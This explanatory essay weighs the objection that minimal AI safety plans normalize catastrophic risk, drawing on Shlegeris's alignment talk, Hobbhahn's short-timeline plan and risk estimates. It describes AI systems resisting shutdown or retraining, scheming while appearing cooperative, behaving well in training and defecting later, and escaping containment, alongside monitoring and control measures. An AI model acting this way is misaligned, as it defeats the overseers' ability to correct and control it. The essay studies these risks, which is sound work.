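# The objection that minimal AI safety plans make an unacceptable risk of catastrophe seem normal

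## What minimal safety plans are and what their critics object to

A minimal safety plan lists the least an AI developer should do to lower the chance of catastrophe if nobody stops AI development. Researchers who worry about AI write these plans mostly for companies and sometimes for governments. They assume that very powerful systems will arrive soon and that the companies building them will not wait for one another. They often acknowledge that their plans would not make the technology safe, and many put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more even if a developer did everything on the list. Critics, most of whom want to halt AI development, object that such plans make an intolerable risk look ordinary. Defenders answer that the race is happening anyway and that a modest plan is better than none.

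### The danger the plans are for

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line. They adjust a system repeatedly until its behavior scores well on some measure, and they cannot fully predict what else it has learned. Sometimes the result is misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what the developers or users intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, gives an example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that stayed in the same place throughout training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

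This sort of error is harmless in a game character but could be dangerous in a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the work, argues that an AI that can finish long and difficult projects has to be good at getting around obstacles. For almost any goal, people who could shut the AI down or retrain it are an obstacle, and resources and influence are useful. So a system with the wrong goals and more ability than its makers would have reason to keep them from interfering, even without malice or a survival instinct.

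The feared catastrophe is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this would require AI systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the chance. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the dangerous behavior in time.

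Racing, which means developing AI at a speed set by the fear that a competitor will get there first, makes all of this worse. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay from the years when safety researchers were first arguing about racing, explains why. A company in a race will do whatever safety work its product needs to function, but will have little time for slower or more theoretical problems. A team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace and hold a system back until it was confident it was safe.

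AI companies can end up in a race even if none of them means harm. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, said in remarks reported by TechSpot (2026) that people at the company understand the stakes well but believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. If several companies believe this about each other, they all speed up.

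### What makes a plan minimal

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes two ways to respond to this danger. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination, so that people can build a safe superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues.

Minimal safety plans belong under Plan 2. They take the race as given and aim to lower the risk within it. In public health this approach is called harm reduction, which means lowering the damage from a dangerous activity without first requiring that it stop. The usual measures include reading a model's written-out reasoning for signs of trouble, building safeguards that hold up even if the model works against them, and setting out an explicit argument that the model could not get past its controls. A plan may require years of expensive work from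 a company and still count as minimal, because it doesn't require a halt, which is an enforced stop, normally international, to building more powerful AI.

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against the race to superintelligence, sorts people into a camp that wants to race safely and a camp that does not want to race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to him, calls this sorting counterproductive because the same person can support both efforts.

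### Four claims inside one objection

Critics tend to make the objection all at once, but it contains four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The residual-risk claim: the chance of catastrophe that remains even if a developer carries out the plan is too high for anyone to impose on the world.
2. The normalization claim: publishing the plan makes that risk look normal and makes racing look legitimate.
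3. The lost-halt claim: the plan lowers the chance of a halt.
4. The complicity claim: those who write the plan or carry it out share the blame for what the racing companies do.

The residual-risk claim is a moral judgment about how likely a catastrophe may acceptably be. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports it by comparing AI with bridges. Bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, and the government would immediately close a bridge forecast to have a 10 to 25 percent chance of killing a single person. A defender of minimal plans can accept both the judgment and the comparison.

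The normalization objection is a psychological claim. The same essay describes a "cultural normalization of extreme risk" at AI companies, where researchers casually compare figures for "p(doom)", their personal estimates of the probability of catastrophe. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent and then cheerfully pointed out that this leaves a 75 to 90 percent chance of avoiding one. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* suggests how such calm might spread, because listeners use social cues to judge a danger and take it about as seriously as the speaker seems to. A safety plan written in the tone of an engineering memo could therefore make its readers calm about the risk.

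That is plausible, but the essay's examples are executives and researchers talking about their own work, not readers who grew calmer after reading a safety plan. And in September 2026 the public had the opposite reaction. After Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic. The article explains that such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but to outsiders it sounded like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

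The lost-halt claim concerns politics, money and staff. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* says that far more funding goes into making the race safer than into stopping it, and that sincere Plan 2 researchers pick up from colleagues who mainly want status a reluctance to endorse a halt in public. The post gives no funding figures, so this is an informed impression. If it is right, minimal plans could reduce support for a halt even if nobody's sense of the danger changed.

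Complicity is about responsibility, and a person can be complicit without influencing anyone's opinion. The Astral Codex Ten essay says that besides declining to fight AI companies, people who worry about AI have kept founding them and leading investment in them.

Any of the four claims can be true while others are false. A 15 percent risk may be far too high to impose, even if the document that states it frightens everyone who reads it. Racing may come to look respectable without a halt becoming less likely, if a halt never had a chance. People may also get used to racing under a plan that leaves very little risk. An army doctor in an unjust war works inside a great wrong, but most people would not blame her for it. An engineer at a racing company may share the blame for its product even if nobody outside the company has heard of him. The complicity claim requires that somebody is doing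 wrong, but this can be a different wrong from the one in the residual-risk claim, since a company that follows only half a plan imposes more risk than the plan's author described.

### The defense

The case for minimal plans also consists of separable claims. These are that the race will probably continue, that a plan lowers the risk if it does, and that writing a plan for a situation doesn't mean endorsing it. None of these contradicts the residual-risk claim, which is why the two sides so often argue without addressing each other's claims.

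The forecast that the race will go on answers the lost-halt claim, because if a halt is very unlikely anyway, a plan can do little to reduce the chance of one. But forecasts like this can help to make themselves true. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Elon Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, explaining his own entry into the race by saying that "it's happening whether I do it or not". If enough people with the power to slow down reason this way, nobody slows down. The case for a minimal plan requires only that the race might go on, however, not that it will.

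The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that, on certain assumptions, a safety plan does not lower risk. Suppose that every AI system eventually fails, that a more powerful system can be expected to do more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let systems grow more powerful before they fail. Then safety work makes the eventual harm worse. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is inevitable. If a measure has a fair chance of preventing the failure, or of delaying it until somebody finds a better method, it can reduce the expected harm. Still, the argument shows that a plan's author has to establish that it lowers risk, even if that seems obvious.

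An author can plan for a situation without endorsing it, which answers much of the complicity claim, at least for people who only write. It is a weaker answer to the normalization claim, because readers may still come away seeing the risk as normal, even if the plan opens with a disclaimer.

### How to read the numbers

A conditional estimate is a probability that assumes something first, for example that developers follow a given plan. An overall estimate covers every way things might go, including the possibility that the plan sits in a drawer:

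overall risk = (chance the plan is in force × risk with it) + (chance it is not × risk without it)

An estimate of the risk under a plan can differ greatly from an estimate of the overall risk. AI 2040 is a set of proposals centered on what Axios' *First look* (2026) calls a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors give their preferred plan a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and that one of them puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does. The 15 percent therefore excludes the scenarios in which the plan doesn't happen, which they consider at least 80 percent likely. Quoting a conditional estimate as an overall one makes its author seem less worried than they are.

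Takeover and extinction are also different events. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die in expectation, and the chance of literal extinction would be around 25 percent. He reasons that AIs with total power would probably kill everyone as a by-product of industrial expansion if they had no motive to spare anyone, but that sparing people would take well under a billionth of their eventual resources, so even a weak motive might be enough. One commenter replied that he could not put the chance of such a motive above 10 to 15 percent. On Greenblatt's figures, a 20 percent risk of takeover implies a 5 percent risk of extinction. Greenblatt adds that the difference should not change much about what people do, since humanity would lose control of its future either way.

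| Whose figure | Figure | Chance of what | Assumption or period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | human extinction | within a decade | Axios |
| MIRI's research leadership | upward of 90% | human extinction | no aggressive policy response soon | MIRI |
| Ryan Greenblatt | about 25% | human extinction | misaligned AIs have taken over | Redwood Research |
| An author of AI 2040 | about 15% | total catastrophe | the preferred plan happens | Rodriguez and Cox |

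All of these figures are personal judgments. Engineers can check a failure rate for bridges against thousands of bridges, but no AI takeover has ever happened, so there is no such record for AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has on different occasions given 10 percent, 10 to 20 percent and more than 50 percent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, though it treats that as a reason to keep monitoring and researching. A critic who holds a plan's author to "20 percent" is therefore relying on a guess. But the uncertainty is also a reason for caution, since a bridge would not open to traffic if its engineers could not say whether its chance of collapse was 1 percent or 50 percent.

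### A plan that leaves a 20 percent risk

Suppose that in an invented world of 8 billion people, a takeover would, for simplicity, kill everyone. If the race continues, the chance of takeover is 30 percent when developers do nothing special and 20 percent when they carry out a certain plan. The plan reduces expected deaths from 2.4 billion to 1.6 billion, saving 800 million lives in expectation (400 million if a takeover kills half of humanity). The remaining 1.6 billion expected deaths are still monstrous, so the residual-risk claim and the case for carrying out the plan are both correct in this example.

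If there is also a 10 percent chance of a halt without the plan, and a halt would cut the risk to 2 percent, the overall risk without the plan is 27.2 percent. If publishing the plan eliminated any chance of a halt, the risk would still be lower, at 20 percent. With these numbers, the plan would be worth publishing even if the lost-halt claim were entirely true.

A pessimist, someone who thinks catastrophe is close to certain if developers build superintelligence with present methods, might put the risk in a continuing race at 95 percent without the plan and 93 percent with it. The overall risk without the plan would then be 85.7 percent, and the plan would do net harm if publishing it lowered the chance of a halt from 10 percent to below about 8 percent. So two people can agree on the arithmetic and reach opposite conclusions about the plan, because they disagree about how much it helps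 and how much it lowers the chance of a halt.

Nine cases follow. Buck Shlegeris's alignment talk and AI companies' safety policies test the normalization claim. AI 2040 and the risk limits in nuclear power, aviation and workplace safety test the residual-risk claim. The 2025 superintelligence statement tests the lost-halt claim, and Coxon's resignation tests the complicity claim. Marius Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan, the histories of needle exchanges and low-tar cigarettes, and the pessimists' proposal of "death with dignity" test the defense, especially its premise that doing something modest is better than doing nothing.

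## A plan's author who decided the risk had come to seem normal: Buck Shlegeris's alignment talk

Some of the most direct evidence for the normalization claim comes from Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who wrote a minimal plan himself. In early 2023 he spoke at a San Francisco Bay Area conference for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. He described how a company might align very powerful AI if it arrived soon. The recording came out on 26 May. The transcript, *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* (2023), followed on 7 June with a new preface in which he regretted the attitude he had taken on stage.

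Shlegeris accepted the residual-risk claim in full. He now put the chance of AI takeover at roughly 10 to 20 percent if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed such AI within ten years. He thought it "totally unacceptable" for companies to impose that much risk on the world by themselves, even to get the benefits a decade sooner. He wrote that losing sight of this had been an "unforced error".

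### The plan in the talk

Shlegeris asked his audience to imagine a company called Magma that is close to having AI powerful enough to transform the world. Magma has to trade off the risk that its AI will seize power if used as fully as possible against the risk that other developers' AI will cause a catastrophe if Magma holds its own back. It would use the AI for tasks that make everyone safer, such as alignment research, fixing security holes in the world's computers and helping governments enforce agreements on AI development.

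The simplest way to build such an AI is roughly what companies were already doing. They train a model on a task with plentiful data, such as predicting internet text, and then train it further on the work they care about, rewarding outputs that look good. Shlegeris saw two ways for this to go wrong. The model may predict the consequences of its outputs better than the people judging them can, so that training rewards it for manipulating those people. Or the model may behave well during training and then act against its developers once it has real power. He called the second problem the King Lear problem, a term from the AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky that refers to the king who gives his realm to the two daughters who flatter him best.

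He proposed modest remedies. Other AI systems could help people judge the outputs. Lear could tell his daughters that the kingdom is theirs, secretly keep power for another week, and watch what they do. Similarly, developers could put a model in situations where it believes it could get away with something catastrophic, and train it against any bad behavior they catch.

Shlegeris did not promise that this would work. He thought the judges would probably learn a lot but still miss things, and he was not sure whether they would miss enough to get everyone killed. He also argued that developers might be fine even with AIs that wanted to kill them, provided the AIs kept failing, much as unpopular dictators survive by making coups hard to organize. At the time he put the overall chance of doom at about 25 percent, though he said his estimate swung wildly from day to day. Yet he summed up the situation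 as not clearly fine but maybe okay, which understandably struck him later as blasé.

Shlegeris told his audience that Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had objected to the talk's title because "the current alignment plan" sounded more like a consensus than it was. Shlegeris thought his claims were not very controversial among people whose fear of AI takeover had led them to do empirical alignment work at large AI companies, but much more controversial among users of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field.

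He also warned that he would mix what companies would do with what they should do, since he expected much of the right course to be obvious to them when the time came. Mixing the two probably did more than the title to make the plan sound respectable. A listener could easily conclude that a company in Magma's position would be behaving well if it did these things and then deployed. But in the preface Shlegeris said that such a company should almost always put a lot of effort into finding an alternative to deploying.

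### Why 10 to 20 percent felt low

Shlegeris had once estimated the danger to be much higher, so 10 to 20 percent felt "pretty chill" by comparison. Similarly, a patient who expects to hear that a tumor has a 60 percent chance of killing him is relieved to hear 15 percent, though the same news would upset someone who came in about a sore knee. Relief is a sensible reaction to the change in the odds, but whether a company may impose a risk on everyone else depends on the odds themselves.

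Shlegeris also spent a lot of time arguing with people whose estimates were far above his, and he fell into the role of defending the plan's chances. High estimates are still common in the field. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers who work on AI safety and other existential risks, the median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and nine respondents said 70 percent or more. Someone who says 15 percent in that group is an optimist by comparison. This is a little awkward for critics of minimal plans, because people who were more worried helped to make the risk look small.

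Shlegeris also saw his job as finding techniques that would help developers make the best of whatever situation they were in, and he left it to others to keep them out of bad ones. In the talk, he had limited his responsibility to a period of one or two years that would begin with AI not very important and end with the economy doubling every month or so. Problems outside that period were for other people to solve. Specializing like this is reasonable, but the talk assumed from the start that Magma was already in trouble, so Shlegeris could discuss its choices at length without asking how anyone had let that happen.

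In a 2025 online argument about *The Problem*, MIRI's case for a halt, a participant on MIRI's side suggested another cause, which is that people who plan for the last years before superintelligence end up playing down how insane the risk is because they can think of many long shots that together seem to add up to a decent chance. The participant thought those long shots would tend to fail together, so having many of them helps less than it seems to. If this is right, planning could itself make planners calmer, since they spend their days thinking of ways for things to go well.

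Shlegeris realized his mistake mostly by talking to Ryan Greenblatt, his colleague at Redwood, and Beth Barnes, who was developing safety standards for AI companies to follow. He saw that his plan would probably not be robust enough to meet Barnes's standards. Until then he had mainly been comparing his figure with other people's, and her work gave him a level of safety to compare it with.

Psychologists have studied similar pressures in simpler settings and found that even a plainly irrelevant number can shift people's estimates a long way. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25 among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those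 who had seen it stop at 65.

Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968) studied the effect of other people's calm. They had students complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke. When two people working for the experimenters were also in the room and ignored the smoke, only one student in ten reported it.

Neither experiment measured whether hearing a calmly stated risk figure makes people willing to accept more risk, as the normalization claim requires. Experimenters could test this directly by giving one group of readers a minimal plan that mentions a 15 percent risk in an even tone, a second group the same plan with a preface like Shlegeris's, and a third group nothing to read. They would then ask everyone how much risk of catastrophe a company may impose on the public.

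### One percent, and something much worse

Shlegeris did not withdraw his plan. Since the talk, he had become more hopeful that companies could be persuaded to take much more care, and he thought people worried about takeover should perhaps aim for enough coordination to bring the overall risk to about 1 percent. One way was to go slower at the end, for instance by automating research and development over a decade instead of going through explosive growth in a single year. Developers would also need much better arguments that their systems were safe, which might come from examining a model's internal workings or from theory that holds for arbitrarily powerful systems.

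But he still thought something even riskier than his plan would probably happen, so he considered it worth some effort to make sure developers did at least this much, alongside the search for something better. He therefore held both the claim about residual risk and the main defense of minimal plans.

His later work has mostly followed the second half of that position. In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Shlegeris described a strict standard under which a developer would want less than a 1 percent chance that its AIs escape during their first year of deployment, and less than 5 percent even if the AIs tried hard to get around its safeguards. This 1 percent differs from the 2023 figure because an AI can escape without taking over. He thought competition would probably keep developers from holding themselves to this standard.

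So he planned for a company that says it cares about AI risk but does little about it, and where ten employees seriously worry about misalignment. They would have perhaps 3 percent of the company's computing power and almost no influence. They could only use safety measures that needed few resources and were easy for everyone else to comply with, because the company would drop anything that got in the way of other people's work. Some commenters on the post thought even this was too hopeful. One objected that practically every useful measure makes somebody's work harder, and guessed that the ten would get more like 0.3 percent of the computing power.

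Shlegeris called the scenario "scarily plausible", which suggests he had not got used to it. He also kept the strict standard in the same post, so readers can see how far short of it the scenario falls.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt arranged five plans, A to E, by how much support they need. His estimates of takeover risk run from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E, where hardly anyone at the company is making a dedicated effort. He recommended working mainly on Plans C and D, which are near the high-risk end. Even Plan A's estimated risk is seven times the level Shlegeris suggested aiming for in 2023.

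In a 2026 forum comment, Shlegeris put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent and added a sad face. This overall estimate is consistent with his 10 to 20 percent for a world in which companies follow the plan, since he expected them to do something riskier.

He has also come to worry more about other disasters. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris said that takeover was not by far the largest source of his uncertainty about how good the future will be. He was also thinking of a few people seizing power, and of humanity staying in control but making terrible choices. He was ranking takeover among other very large dangers, though a critic might take this as a sign that it had come to seem ordinary to him again.

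The same conversation includes a good example of how arithmetic can make a huge risk look acceptable. Greenblatt supposed that the future would by default achieve 10 percent of its potential value if AI did not take over, and that the chance of takeover was 5 percent. He then imagined a way to raise the 10 percent to 50, at the price of an 80 percent chance of takeover. Counting a takeover as worth nothing, the expected values are:

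default: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 percent of the potential value

gamble: 0.20 × 50 = 10 percent of the potential value

The gamble comes out slightly ahead, although it makes takeover sixteen times as likely. Greenblatt immediately said that it would be a messed-up trade to make. Someone who did such calculations every day without saying so might eventually stop noticing what the 80 percent meant.

### The Challenger comparison

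The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the best-known term for this kind of drift, the normalization of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986, after years of trouble with the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. A joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

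Hot gas should never have damaged the O-rings, according to the design. When engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they studied it, decided the joint had enough margin and kept flying. Later flights produced more damage, some of it worse, and each time engineers and managers judged it acceptable, partly because the earlier damage had done no harm. Vaughan did not believe the managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. They were under heavy pressure to keep to the schedule, but they mostly followed the rules, and whatever they had accepted last time became the starting point for the next decision.

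The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in such cold. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. By the time the program ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, a rate close to the engineers' estimate.

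Shlegeris's slip resembles what Vaughan describes in that nobody lied or set out to be reckless. His sense of what was tolerable moved because he judged each new figure against the one before, and because the people around him were doing something similar.

Shlegeris and NASA got used to danger for different reasons. NASA kept surviving it, and every shuttle that came home seemed to confirm that the seals were good enough. Shlegeris had no such reassurance, because no AI takeover had been attempted and survived. He also knew roughly how large the risk was, while NASA's managers had talked themselves into a tiny number. His problem was that he had stopped feeling how bad the risk was, which is easier to correct than a wrong estimate. A couple of frank conversations were enough for him, but a manager who sincerely believes the risk is 1 in 100,000 needs new evidence.

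The gap between NASA's engineers and managers is also a weak comparison. The managers could approve a launch with a clear conscience because they thought the danger was tiny. Dario Amodei of Anthropic does not think the danger of AI is tiny, and his company builds the technology anyway. Shlegeris worked outside the AI companies and had no launch date to meet. Vaughan's account would fit a company better, especially one that releases successive models with known flaws and takes each uneventful release as a sign that the flaws are tolerable.

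### Authors, readers and an alarmed optimist

Shlegeris's admission shows that a careful person can write a plan without stopping to think about a risk he would call unacceptable if he did, but not how often this happens. He is unusually candid. Other authors may have made the same mistake without noticing or admitting it, or may never have made it.

The philosopher William MacAskill made a related concession after a critic complained that his response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacked the appropriate alarm. MacAskill had some sympathy with the complaint, since many readers would not know his broader views, and he said that he does consider the current situation crazy. There is no sign that he had stopped seeing the danger, but his readers could not tell from the piece how worried he was.

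The objection is usually about how minimal plans affect their readers, and the talk is weaker evidence for that. None of the causes Shlegeris listed involves reading somebody else's safety plan, and his sense of the risk had drifted before he wrote his own. He may have made his audience calmer about the risk too, but nobody seems to have asked them. People who read the transcript now are told at the start that this is not the plan humanity deserves.

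A low estimate doesn't have to make people calm, either. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes a philosophy blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put the chance of extinction or loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. The blogger arrived at this by guessing how likely humanity is to avoid disaster at each of five stages:

| Way of avoiding disaster | Chance that it works, if the earlier ones have not |
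|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% |
| The AI proves unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent. The blogger considers himself a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have looked into the subject. He still calls the figure insane and wants the world to do far more to prevent an AI catastrophe.

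Harms thinks the estimate is much too low. He argues that multiplying guesses in this way can make almost anything look unlikely, and that the list leaves out other routes to disaster, such as a rogue AI that seizes power in a world where most AIs are well behaved. But he praises the blogger's reaction and says this mood is typically missing among skeptics of the danger. The blogger, too, knew that most people around the subject gave higher figures than his own, and this did not reassure him. He thought misaligned AI was much more likely than a car accident to kill his readers.

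## Marius Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan and the argument that a plan beats having none

Shlegeris kept his plan even after it began to alarm him again, because he expected companies to do something worse. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, worried that companies had no detailed plan. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, posted on LessWrong on 2 January 2025, he wrote that models were becoming capable enough that it was irresponsible to continue without one. He knew of a few lists of safety measures, including one by Holden Karnofsky from 2022, but thought they were not detailed enough given the stakes.

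Hobbhahn mainly wanted to prompt better plans than his own. He imagined an AI company telling him that it fully expected to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work. The company would carry out whatever plan he gave it but would not accept a delay of more than three months. He wanted to have the best possible answer ready, and he did not think his suggestions were anywhere near sufficient.

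### The least a company should do

Hobbhahn thought it plausible that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company without any loss of ability. A year later, companies might be running between ten thousand and a million automated researchers. This was his median forecast, but he argued that even someone who gives such a schedule a 10 percent chance should want a plan for it.

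Hobbhahn named two minimum goals for a company. First, it must stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and stop the model from copying itself to outside computers, because safety measures do little good if a copy runs without them. Second, it must make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up research isn't successfully scheming, which means secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate. A company that met both goals could set that AI to work on safety, perhaps fitting a century of human research into less than a year, and use the results to make the next system safe.

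The measures come in two layers. The first, which Hobbhahn considered absolutely necessary, consists of keeping a model's written-out reasoning readable, monitoring what the model thinks and does, containing it in case it is hostile, learning how scheming arises, testing these defenses, and guarding the company against spies and hackers. The second includes better training methods, basic research into how models work, openness about the company's plans, and a safety culture so strict that he thought only militaries might have one today. He left out a third, fourth and fifth layer that a great plan would contain. He compared the plan to giving a car brakes but not yet seatbelts or airbags.

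Hobbhahn was frank about the plan's weaknesses. It assumes that the company's leaders are trustworthy, that no war intervenes and that nobody sabotages the training. It is also inconsistent in places. He wanted companies to accept up to twice the cost in ordinary uses, and up to five times in high-stakes ones, to keep a model's reasoning readable, but a company that won't wait more than three months might refuse that expense too. He didn't say how much risk would remain if a company did everything he asked, though he wrote that a better version would state this and how much risk the developer was willing to take.

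### Why even a poor plan might help

Writing a plan down shows its author what is missing. Hobbhahn found several of these faults in his own plan while writing it. Pessimists such as MIRI's leaders have made the same point. They disagreed with OpenAI's early plan to use AI to align AI, but they praised the company for publishing it and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same, because writing a plan makes a project's members put their crucial assumptions in one place.

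Once a plan is public, outsiders can criticize it. This is why the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, ranks a shared plan above a private one and a private one above none, however good or bad the plan is. The benefit depends on people reading the plan. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has said that in his experience hardly anyone outside the company cares whether its long safety paper is consistent or likely to work, except for people who dismiss it without reading it.

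A plan also helps people decide where to put scarce effort. Some security measures take years to build, so a company that will need them in 2027 has to start well before the need is obvious. Hobbhahn said that writing the post was a good exercise in setting priorities. Commenters discussed a prize for the best short-timeline plan, and a contest for better plans appeared on the forum that July.

Lastly, people can hold a company to what it has published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores AI companies' safety policies. Anthropic got 25 percent for its plans to develop ways of assuring that its advanced models are safe, because its commitments were too vague. Those plans could not have been scored if Anthropic had published nothing. But a vague promise is hard to break, so a weak plan may give critics very little to hold a company to.

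### Compared with what?

The argument compares a race in which companies have a plan with the same race in which they have none. It assumes that a halt is not a realistic alternative, though its defenders often leave this unspoken. Hobbhahn stated explicitly that, for the purposes of the post, he assumed nobody would be willing to stop racing, and he called this a conservative assumption.

For an engineer, assuming a short timeline is conservative, since a measure that works in a three-month rush should also work when there is more time. A halt advocate would say that this assumption concedes the point in dispute. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an essay on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a globally coordinated halt and argues that something has gone wrong if AI companies get a vote on it. On this view, Hobbhahn's imaginary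 company should not be allowed to build the AI at all.

Hobbhahn's plan does address stopping. He doubted that companies could develop a proper safety culture in time, so he would settle first for leaders agreeing on what evidence would make them pause development, and then actively looking for it. This is much less than a halt, because if one company paused alone, its competitors would continue.

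Some replies challenged the same premise. A commenter named Akash pointed out that the plan leaves out governments, including any work that might make the United States government more likely to step in, or more useful if it did. He suggested demonstrating dangerous AI abilities to officials, training people to brief them, and preparing proposals for when they become alarmed. He also wanted trailing companies to decide in advance what they would do if one company pulled far ahead. Akash thought people should be very unsure how Washington would react, since it has changed course quickly before, such as after the September 11 attacks. Another commenter thought a sudden rise in government interest would be the moment to get a treaty passed.

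Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see a detailed post with government as the main lever, and that writing one might bring out good insights about priorities. He did not defend leaving governments out of his own plan. Akash had said that he wasn't really criticizing the post and thought its assumption was reasonable. A plan that leaves governments out does little harm if someone else writes one that includes them. The claim that such plans lose the chance of a halt would be stronger if nearly everyone planning for short timelines made Hobbhahn's assumption, because then hardly anyone would be doing the work that might make it false.

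The plan also contains little about competitors. One commenter noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly as capable as OpenAI's o1 about nine weeks after o1 came out, probably without stealing any weights. A company that followed Hobbhahn's plan perfectly might therefore have only weeks before a less careful competitor caught up. But even a plan for very short timelines doesn't have to assume that companies will keep racing to build vastly superhuman AI. Another commenter, planning for the same two or three years, proposed that nobody build it and that companies use the AI they already had to speed up work on rules and ways of verifying them.

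### Shah's complaint about doom

Shah broadly liked the plan but thought the post had an unwarranted "doom mentality". Hobbhahn had written that any plan without the first layer would very likely end in catastrophe. Shah asked readers to imagine a company that keeps its model's reasoning readable and monitors it, but skips the further containment measures meant as a second line of defense. Taken literally, Hobbhahn's claim implies that this company is very likely headed for catastrophe. Shah found it hard to see how anyone could believe this without also believing that the full plan would very likely fail, since the second line of defense alone would otherwise have to turn near-certain disaster into probable success. He thought the company in his example would very likely keep its first research AI from scheming successfully.

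Hobbhahn conceded the point. He replied he should have said that leaving out such a measure would clearly create more risk than he, or humanity, ought to accept, and that this threshold was far below certain catastrophe.

The new wording makes the plan more coherent, since each measure now only has to lower the risk by a worthwhile amount. But Hobbhahn did not say what his threshold is or whether the complete plan would bring the risk below it. If he would accept a risk of 5 percent and the plan leaves a risk of 15 percent, by his own standard a company should not go ahead even after doing everything on his list. Shlegeris reached that conclusion about his own plan in 2023.

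The exchange is also slight evidence against the normalization claim, because someone who runs safety work at one of the racing companies thought a minimal plan expressed too much alarm. He isn't a typical reader, but Hobbhahn repeatedly calls the plan inadequate in his post, which is unlikely to make the risk seem ordinary.

### Eight things that all have to go right

Michael Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, makes a more general criticism. Many plans consist of steps that each depend on some condition, so the whole plan fails if a single condition does. His example is the safety paper that Google DeepMind published in April 2025, which he considered the best plan from any frontier developer he knew of. He counted eight conditions and said there were many more:

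1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps.
2. When new abilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Somebody can tell which level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests bring out dangerous abilities if a model has them.
5. Google can align the AI that helps with alignment research, or can easily spot its misalignment, or doesn't need it to be aligned.
6. Google spends enough computing power on alignment instead of something more profitable.
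7. An AI good enough to solve alignment is not itself a threat to humanity's existence.
8. An AI short of superintelligence is able to solve alignment.

Suppose that each condition has a 90 percent chance of holding and that they are independent, so that learning about one says nothing about the others. The chance that all eight hold is then 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

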